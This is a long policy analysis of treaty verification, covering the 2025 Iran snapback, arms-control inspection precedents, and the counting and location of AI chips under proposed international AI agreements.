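### The European trigger of 2025

Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 but kept it open without going to the Council. By 2025 they were running out of time because resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October, and they notified the Council on 28 August. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium exceeded 8,400 kilograms, more than 40 times the agreed limit, and inspectors could no longer account for the most highly enriched part of it after the Israeli and American strikes in June. According to Security Council Report's *Vote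 on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), the Europeans had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have continued the relief. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted for it, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal for six months failed, with every member voting as before. The 30 days ended at midnight GMT on 27 September, when, under the Europeans' interpretation, six old resolutions came back into force.

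Iran, Russia and China say this never happened. The letters summarised in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) contain most of the legal argument.

| Objection | European answer | What the texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| The three states had broken the deal themselves, so they could not invoke it. | They met the conditions in paragraph 11. | Paragraph 11 requires a participant's belief that there is a breach. It has no test of the accuser's own record. |
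| They had not exhausted the dispute procedure, which all the participants never agreed had begun. | They activated it in January 2020, and the deal's coordinator confirmed this. | The resolution "encourages" use of the procedure. The deal asks the accuser to describe its efforts to exhaust it. |
| Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, taking all sanctions with it. | Snapback had already finished. | Paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have returned. |

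The Europeans' reading fits the text better. The dispute about expiry depends entirely on whether the trigger was valid, and any participant could start the dispute procedure without the others' consent. UN Press's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the British representative's argument that the resolution requires only a participant's notification.

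The objection about the Europeans' own conduct has more force. The deal required them to lift certain sanctions in October 2023, and they kept some of them. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that a state which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. The Europeans could reply that Iran had been in breach since 2019, and Iran could reply that the United States had been in breach since 2018. But if any earlier breach prevented a state from triggering snapback, the mechanism would have been useless after a few years, because nearly every party to a long agreement falls short somewhere. The negotiators could have given a court or arbitrator ten days to rule on whether an earlier breach had this effect, but they did not, so each government has decided for itself.

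### Sanctions that half the machinery ignores

The reversed vote applied to only one decision, and since September 2025 Russia and China have blocked most of the others that the sanctions need. The restored sanctions committee works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how the two states objected to the committee's reports and to an updated sanctions list, and wrote letters denying that the committee existed. The committee had held no meetings by June 2026, although it had let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze.

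The dispute also disrupted unrelated Council business. The Council could not agree on chairs for any of its committees in 2026, a deadlock that had lasted eight months by August, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The panel of experts meant to investigate violations never started work, because Russia and China rejected all eight candidates. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate by a year, with eleven votes in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. After the vote, Britain insisted that the sanctions were "fully in force", according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

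France is looking for another way to monitor the sanctions. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a team of willing states, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea. Such a team could publish evidence, but it would not bind Russia. According to VOA, the United States accuses Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in violation of a restored resolution. Iran has not changed its position either. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter of 2 December in which Iran told the UN that the organization had no mandate even to write reports on resolution 2231.

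Snapback still had some effect, because most of the Council treats the sanctions as binding and banks in those countries will comply with them. But a drafter who wants sanctions to return automatically also has to restore the committee that administers them, by appointing its chair and experts in advance, with terms that start the day the sanctions return.

### Choosing the trigger and the penalty

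Resolution 2231 "terminated" the old sanctions but allowed them to return, which is close to suspending them. Suspension, like other reversible steps, suits the early part of an agreement, but businesses are slow to invest where sanctions may return. Paragraph 14 gave them some protection by covering contracts signed before a snapback, but only if the work was also consistent with the old resolutions. That condition excluded much of what those resolutions had prohibited. A better compromise is to suspend sanctions at first, then terminate them in portions, each after a later certified step.

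Snapback also had to restore all six resolutions at once. The Europeans waited more than five years to use it, partly because they expected it to end the deal. The option was due to expire in October 2025, so they had to use it before then, and the sanctions returned less than three weeks after Iran had agreed on new arrangements with the inspectors. A smaller penalty, such as restoring one resolution, would have been easier to use earlier. But it might not have worked, since Iran had said it would treat even a partial restoration as grounds to stop performing. Drafters can at least avoid the deadline problem by pausing the expiry date whenever a complaint is pending.

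A vote by nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, without vetoes, would partly protect the accuser from a veto, as an automatic penalty does, and the accused from a lone accuser, as an ordinary vote does. If members had voted in line with their actual votes or statements, this rule would have restored the sanctions in 2025 and rejected the American attempt in 2020, without anyone having to decide who counted as a participant. Russia and China might never have agreed to it in 2015, since permanent members guard the veto closely, but parties outside the Security Council don't face that obstacle.

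How much evidence the trigger should need depends on what the penalty costs if the accusation is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that B is in breach, after allowing for false alarms. Let $I$ be the cost to both sides of penalising an innocent B, and $G$ the loss that the penalty prevents if B is guilty. The penalty is worth imposing if $pG > (1-p)I$, or

$$p > \frac{I}{I+G}$$

With some invented figures, the required probability varies a great deal.

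| Response | Cost if B is innocent | Loss prevented if B is guilty | Better than doing nothing if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra inspection | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Paying B's next instalment into a bank | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Restoring all sanctions | 90 | 60 | 60% |

When all three responses are available, A should compare them with each other as well as with doing nothing. A should hold back the instalment only above 30 per cent and restore all sanctions only above 73 per cent. If full sanctions were the only option, A would impose them at 65 per cent and do nothing at 55 per cent, although holding back the instalment would be better in both cases.

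Resolution 2231 combined the heaviest penalty with a very low requirement, one participant's belief. In 2025 this mattered little, because the inspectors had measured the excess uranium and nobody could seriously call the accusation a mistake. With weaker evidence it would be dangerous, because the accuser doesn't pay the whole cost of being wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 90 falls on B. A then counts only 30 as its own cost, so it is willing to restore sanctions at 33 per cent. If A stands to lose a deposit of 60 whenever the certifier rejects its accusation, its threshold returns to 60 per cent. A clause could put these points together:

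> A party that alleges a breach shall name the article and the evidence in writing. A then pays B's next instalment into the bank. The commission shall report one of three findings within thirty days. If the breach is "proved", A may restore all suspended sanctions until B complies. If there is "serious doubt", the bank holds the instalment until a further inspection. If the allegation is "unfounded", the bank pays B with interest and the accuser forfeits its deposit.

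The bank lawfully ties up money while somebody decides who is right, as the American bonds of March 1999 did without permission. The deposit is the weak point, because a poor party that sees a real breach may not be able to afford the deposit needed to make an accusation. The commission should therefore be able to open a case itself, on evidence from anyone.

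## Working out how much verification is enough

Inspectors can't look everywhere, so the parties to an agreement have to decide what chance of missing a breach they can accept. The acceptable chance depends on what B would gain by cheating, what it would lose if inspectors caught it, and how quickly cheating would give it a decisive advantage.

### Detection, penalty and time

Let $p$ be the chance that B's cheating leads to a penalty, $F$ the size of the penalty and $G$ what B gains by cheating. Cheating does not pay when

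$$pF > G$$

This is why B's deposit in the worked exchange had to double to 200 when the certifier had only a 50 per cent chance of ruling against B. Better inspectors reduce the deposit needed, but only if others act on what they find. Suppose B again gains 100 by cheating, inspectors find nine hidden stores in ten, the certifier rules against B in 60 per cent of those cases, and the other parties then impose the penalty half the time. The chance of a penalty is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed 370. Perfect inspectors would lower that threshold only to 333. If the penalty followed automatically from the ruling, as in a snapback clause, the threshold would fall to 185 even with the original inspectors.

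The rule fails when B expects to be strong enough to ignore the penalty by the time it arrives. Detection has to come early enough for the other side to respond within the breakout time, which is how long a party that starts cheating needs to gain a decisive result. The US negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit.

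Suppose B needs six months to rebuild an army that could overrun A, and A needs two months to bring its troops back. Only inspections in the first four months are useful. If A inspects monthly and each visit has a 60 per cent chance of finding the rearmament, A has four chances, and the probability of detecting it in time is $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97 per cent. If B needs only three months, A has one chance, and the probability falls to 60 per cent. Keeping A's troops close enough to return in one month would raise that to 84 per cent without any change to the inspections.

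An agreement can also lengthen the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal cut Iran's centrifuges and its uranium stockpile. According to American estimates, this raised the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

### Inspecting 18 sites out of 200

Suppose B has declared 200 sites and hides banned weapons at ten of them. A inspects 18 a year, chosen at random, and each inspection finds whatever is there. The chance that A misses all ten is

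$$\binom{190}{18} \bigg/ \binom{200}{18} \approx 0.38$$

so A has about a 62 per cent chance of catching at least one, although it visits only 9 per cent of the sites.

| Sites with hidden weapons | Inspections a year | An inspection finds hidden weapons | Chance of catching at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | Always | 62% |
| 10 | 18 | Half the time | 37% |
| 10 | 51 | Always | 95% |
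| 1 | 18 | Always | 9% |

Cheating at one site is much harder to catch than cheating at ten, but B gains less from it. If each hidden site is worth 10 to B, deterring ten sites takes a penalty above 161 and deterring one takes a penalty above 111, so a fixed penalty of 170 deters both. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to the offence, however, B risks losing only 17 for a single site. With a 9 per cent chance of detection, B's expected loss is 1.5, against a gain of 10. Proportionate penalties therefore make small breaches attractive. A drafter can counter this by making B forfeit a fixed deposit for any deliberate concealment, however small.

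These figures also help determine what should trigger the next step. If A starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that B is hiding weapons at ten sites, 18 clean inspections lower this only to 9 per cent, which is weak support for a step A can't undo. Fifty-one clean inspections lower it to about 1 per cent. If inspectors find weapons at one site, there are probably more, since one bad site in a random sample of 18 suggests about eleven in all. A find should therefore trigger further inspections before the certifier sets the penalty. Sampling can't detect weapons at sites B never declared, because the sample includes only declared sites.

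### What one alarm is worth

Inspectors can also accuse an honest party. Suppose that 2 per cent of parties cheat, and that a test catches 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, the test flags 18 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest parties. Only 18 of the 67 flagged parties have cheated, so a flagged party has a 27 per cent chance of being in breach. If inspectors then run a second, independent and equally accurate test on those 67 parties, it flags about 16 of the cheats and two or three of the honest parties. A party flagged by both tests therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of being in breach.

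By the thresholds in the sanctions example (10 per cent for an extra inspection, 30 for holding back an instalment and 73 for restoring all sanctions), one alarm justifies only an extra inspection. Two alarms justify restoring all sanctions if they are independent, but two analysts who study the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 49 honest parties that the first had wrongly flagged, the chance of a breach after two alarms would be only 40 per cent. It is safer to follow a photograph with a different kind of evidence, such as a soil sample.

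Requiring two alarms catches only 81 per cent of cheats instead of 90, and the second test uses up some of the breakout time. The second alarm may also be unnecessary against a party with a bad record. If 20 per cent of parties like B cheat, the first alarm already means an 82 per cent chance of a breach. But A should not be free to leave at the first alarm, because false alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do over the steps of a staged exchange.

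### Satellites, and thirty Americans at a factory gate

The first American–Soviet arms agreements relied on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence) because Moscow would not admit inspectors. The SALT I agreement of 1972 therefore limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites can find undeclared sites, and they don't depend on the other side's cooperation. But the state that owns them judges its own evidence and may be unwilling to publish the images that would convince others.

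Verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required on-site inspectors. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single missile proves a breach. But the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 kept making a permitted missile with a similar-looking first stage. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The inspectors X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, while Soviet inspectors checked the output of a plant in Utah.

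The inspectors checked everything that came through one gate, so they had little chance of missing an SS-20 there, but they learned nothing about other factories. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The treaty itself ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a different missile with a banned range. Russia insisted that the missile's range was legal.

### New START, with and without inspectors

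New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, and the two exchanged large amounts of data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, in one type of inspection the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host couldn't predict which missile they would choose, so it risked being caught if it put extra warheads on any of them.

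Verification ended years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded with countermeasures (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

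A few days later Russia promised to respect the old limits as long as Washington did, as Wolf (2026) reported. This is a conditional commitment with no certifier or inspections. Satellites can still give each side a fair idea of how many silos, submarines and bombers the other has. But they can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so either side could load spare warheads onto its existing missiles, and the other might not find out.

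The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump had already turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep the limits while they negotiated. In it, Daryl Kimball urges the nuclear powers to pledge not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. Without inspectors, that pledge would be as hard to check as Russia's.

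On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China might accept a voluntary three-way limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. Satellites are also better at checking limits on launchers than other kinds of limit. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* reports that American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, but they have agreed on nothing.

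### Nuclear safeguards: how much, and how soon

The IAEA has the different task of checking that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow nuclear precedents for AI often confuse these safeguards with arms control verification. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion inside one state, while arms control verification shows states whether their rivals are keeping to agreed limits.

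The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material before a state could make it into a bomb. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors try to detect its loss within a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is plutonium still inside spent fuel, and within a year if it is uranium that needs much more enrichment. These deadlines are in effect breakout times, because they reflect how long a state would take to turn each material into bomb parts.

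At large plants, measurement error can exceed the amount of missing material that inspectors need to detect. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could appear to be missing even if none had been stolen. Raising the alarm at 8 kilograms would cause constant false alarms, but waiting for 80 could let enough plutonium for several bombs go undetected. The IAEA therefore adds cameras and seals, which can show that material has not moved even when it can't be weighed precisely.

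The goals can do little when a state keeps inspectors out, as Iran has. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). They can no longer locate 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is more than ten significant quantities. By the IAEA's own standard, they should account for this material about once a month. This supports Panda and McKeon's view that the main obstacles to verification have been political.

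### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was meant to deal with undeclared sites by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, sends the inspectors, and its Executive Council can stop them only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. As with snapback, the accuser can start the process without a vote, and it goes ahead unless the accused gets enough votes to block it.

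The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 108 hours it must give the inspectors some access inside. Once on the site, they have 84 hours to inspect it. A cheating state could therefore have a day to drive things away unrecorded and four more to clean up, which is enough time to move some shells, though perhaps not to remove every chemical trace from a production line.

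No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as the OPCW's director-general confirmed in the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that states are held back by politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. The United States had by then repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not use such rights against a violator backed by a great power. An accuser also has to consider that if inspectors find nothing, the accused will present this as an acquittal, even though failing to find a well-hidden weapon proves little.

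States have used gentler substitutes for challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere. In March 2026 five European states asked Russia for a clarification under the convention, and Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). These methods have produced evidence but mostly depend on the consent of the state concerned. The unused right to request a challenge inspection may still deter someone from building a large secret factory. It would deter more if states believed that anyone would use it, and if they had all made the basic preparations. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airport or border crossing its inspectors should use to enter.

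Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that measurements should trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would avoid the diplomatic damage, but the trigger would also produce false alarms. It should therefore lead only to an inspection, never directly to a penalty. A 27 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify an inspection.

### Who inspects: the Uppsala figures

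In a project run by Uppsala University in April 2026, the same researchers analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, an institution carried out the inspections in 47 per cent. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means come from two-party treaties.

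The main reason is probably practical. Two states need two teams of inspectors, but if each of 100 states had to inspect all the others, they would need 9,900 separate arrangements. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as hostile, which matters most when a state is accused. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that institutions handled nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the same data, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms.

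These are counts of treaty clauses, not of inspections. A provision for challenge inspections that nobody has requested counts as a mechanism, and so does the thirteen years of monitoring at the gate in Votkinsk. Many of the two-party clauses also come from a single pair of rivals, so they are weak evidence of how two unequal states would inspect each other.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) used the Uppsala data to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. New START scored 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the 2015 Iran deal 49, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. The researchers think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does, since Washington and Moscow were equally keen and able to inspect each other. Technology may explain some of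 them too, because a laboratory that grows germs for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon. The scores also depend on how the researchers weighted each feature.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three limits on the comparison with AI. The first is that sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics, and inspectors have to check what its makers do with it.

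Pay is the second limit. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already struggles to keep its experts because it caps most inspectors' service at seven years. Finally, the researchers say that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months and that inspection rules would have to keep up. Countries can update a treaty's annexes, but slowly. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, more than two years passed before the convention's list of controlled chemicals included that family of nerve agents.

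### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

A state can have honest reasons for keeping inspectors out. An inspector looking for chemical weapons in a military laboratory may also see a new radar, and inspecting a company may expose a trade secret. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets inspectors in but allows the host to hide anything unrelated to the agreement.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only one inspector to the most sensitive rooms. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present, or let inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the parts inspectors couldn't see are harmless, for example by lifting one corner of a cover. According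 to Tucker, British officials who rehearsed such inspections at their own government's facilities concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They also noticed that inspectors became suspicious when the hosts were too helpful.

New START applied the same idea to warheads by letting the host cover them as long as inspectors could still count them. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that could take this further by letting one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another state without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a compliance test for AI could reveal as little as a yes or a no.

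Each restriction on inspectors lowers the chance of detecting a breach. If weapons are in one of a site's 20 buildings and inspectors may choose five, they have a 25 per cent chance of picking the right one. The certifier also needs a rule on refusals. Suppose a cheating B would refuse access to a room 90 per cent of the time and an honest B 30 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises a 2 per cent chance of a breach only to 6 per cent. After one alarm, the same refusal raises the chance from 27 to 52 per cent, which is enough to hold back an instalment. The certifier should therefore give a refusal little weight in a routine inspection, but much more in one triggered by an alarm.

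Inspectors learn where a building is even when covers and closed doors hide a design from them. Iran's mission in Vienna claimed on 18 November that inspectors' information could help someone target its facilities, according to The Jewish Press. The claim is convenient for a government that may be hiding uranium, but it isn't absurd after the strikes of 2025 and 2026. The IAEA could report only how much uranium it had found and keep the location secret, but Iran would still have to trust the agency's staff and computers with the fact an attacker would most want to know.

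## Verifying how many AI chips a country has and where they are

AI models are harder to track than uranium because they are computer files that their owners can copy in minutes and keep anywhere. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore start with AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms because they are physical objects.

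Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Those factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which together use enough electricity to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several buildings.

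### How many hidden chips would matter

Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations. That is about ten times what the most powerful systems of 2024 took, by the figure in Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A country that wants to break the ban hides $N$ chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 achieves in practice. The banned run then takes

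$$T = \frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times N} \text{ seconds}$$

With 10,000 hidden chips, this comes to 25 million seconds, or 289 days, and with 100,000 it is 29 days. These are the breakout times if the banned model would give its owner a decisive advantage.

Both figures are shrinking because algorithms are improving and chips are getting faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), said that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and that the ratio would reach seventeen by 2027. The H100 figure is also roughly right for a Huawei chip, so a country could cut its breakout time to about a fifth by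 smuggling in the best American chips.

| Hidden chips | As above | After a year of better algorithms (a factor of three) | With chips five times as fast | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 58 days | 19 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 6 days | 2 days |

Inspections every three months would leave plenty of time to respond to the 289-day run and about five days to respond to the 96-day one. The other runs could start and finish between two visits. Better algorithms could also let a developer train an equally capable model with a third as many operations and stay within the ban's limit, so the text needs a limit that falls over time.

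### Records, a register and counts on site

Inspectors have five main ways to keep track of chips.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Access it needs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Purchases that no declared site explains | Home-made chips, sales through shell companies | Company books, customs and bank data | Export-control officials use parts of it |
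| Chip register | Owners whose chips don't match their entries | Chips that nobody declared | A law that makes owners report | Feasible within a year |
| Counts, seals and cameras | Chips taken from declared sites | Undeclared sites | Inspectors inside data centres | Feasible now, given consent |
| Satellite and power-grid evidence | Very large hidden sites | Small, buried or disguised sites | None for satellites; meters or spying for the grid | Available |
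| Location by signal delay | Chips moved far from their registered place | Chips whose secret key someone has copied | Software or a device on every chip | On sale, but not secure against a state |

A chip changes hands several times between the factory and the data centre, so inspectors can compare each seller's records with the buyer's. They can also use customs data to check the total. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres could use, its government needs to explain the excess. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks the buyers of American arms before and after delivery.

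Each operator enters its chips and their locations in a register and updates the entry after every sale. Inspectors use the register as a record of what they should expect to find, like the list of weapons annexed to the invented ceasefire. The register alone doesn't prove how many chips a country has or where they are, because a cheat would leave chips off it.

If a country keeps a register of its chips, inspectors can check it by examining a small sample. Suppose the country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 1,000 are missing, they need to ask for 3,000 for the same chance. The host could show them empty casings or borrow chips from another site, so inspectors would also open some machines,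 seal others and leave cameras running. Scher and Thiergart note that nuclear treaties have allowed comparable monitoring. They suggest moving chips into fewer buildings, which would reduce the number of sites to guard without changing who owns or uses the chips.

Genuine chip failures are a bigger problem. If 2 per cent of the million chips fail every year, operators will remove 20,000 from the racks, twice as many as the hidden 10,000. A host could report working chips as dead and ship them to a secret site, so operators should have to keep every dead chip until an inspector has watched it being destroyed.

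### Looking for a data centre that nobody declared

These counts would miss a hidden cluster, but the cluster would still need electricity. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, so 10,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use. A cluster of 100,000 draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

Nearly all the power AI chips use turns into heat, which infrared satellites can detect. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating a site's computation from its electricity use, though they expect this to expose only large violations. They list ways to hide a site, such as building it underground, pumping the heat into a lake or sea, or putting the chips inside a power station, where heat and heavy cables are normal.

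A secret site's staff are harder to disguise than its buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, treats satellite images as a supplement and gives more weight to whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary espionage, none of which needs new technology. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent with 200 such people and 39 per cent with 50. A cheating government would keep the team small and watch it closely, so inspectors need a right to interview staff in private, even when nobody has complained.

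A bill passed by the US Senate would, if it becomes law, give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An engineer who reported on the secret government data centre where they worked would take a much greater risk than an employee who reports a smuggler, and would probably need a safe way out of the country as well as money.

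### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

If a trusted server in Singapore receives the signed reply from a chip registered there within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away in southern China, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and at least 17 even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light. Because a cheat can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has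 left, since the network may just be busy, so the server should test many times and use the fastest reply.

The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then sign the replies while the chip works in Shenzhen. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that current chips were not designed to resist an attacker with a state's resources. The original report describes a possible remedy, a small secure processor sealed together with the chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. It estimated that developing this device would take one to two years, and that producing it in quantity and fitting it to existing chips would take another year.

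### American law and Nvidia's software

Location checks are already in commercial use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from data about the server and from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

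Congress is close to making such checks compulsory. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill has yet to pass. Representative Bill Huizenga's June version of the chip measure, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. Regular on-site audits, signal-delay checks, or statements from a trusted operator that no chip is missing would count. The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user.

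The June text does not direct the department to require new hardware or a "kill switch" that disables a chip remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported Nvidia's argument that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in. Checks that only read a chip's location avoid much of that danger, and they can start sooner because they work on chips customers already have. But software without new hardware does little to protect the key.

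These measures serve one government's export controls, so rivals could not simply adopt them in an agreement. Huizenga's text exempts every chip inside the United States, so Washington would learn where China's imported chips are without Beijing learning anything in return. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. In a mutual agreement, both sides would have to examine the software, and a body they both accept would have to run the servers that time the replies.

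### Where the three reports disagree

The reports from MIRI, Oxford, and Baker and his colleagues agree that states can verify a lot, but they make different assumptions about what a cheating state could hide.

| Report | Smallest collection of chips to worry about | How soon checks could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | About 5,000, if several such groups work together | Inspections at once; secure location checks in two years or more |
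| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Thousands, used for several months | Staff-based checks with little preparation; no date for secure chips or monitoring devices |
| Harack and colleagues | No lower limit, since small data centres can work together | A few years for rules on data centres, with serious effort |

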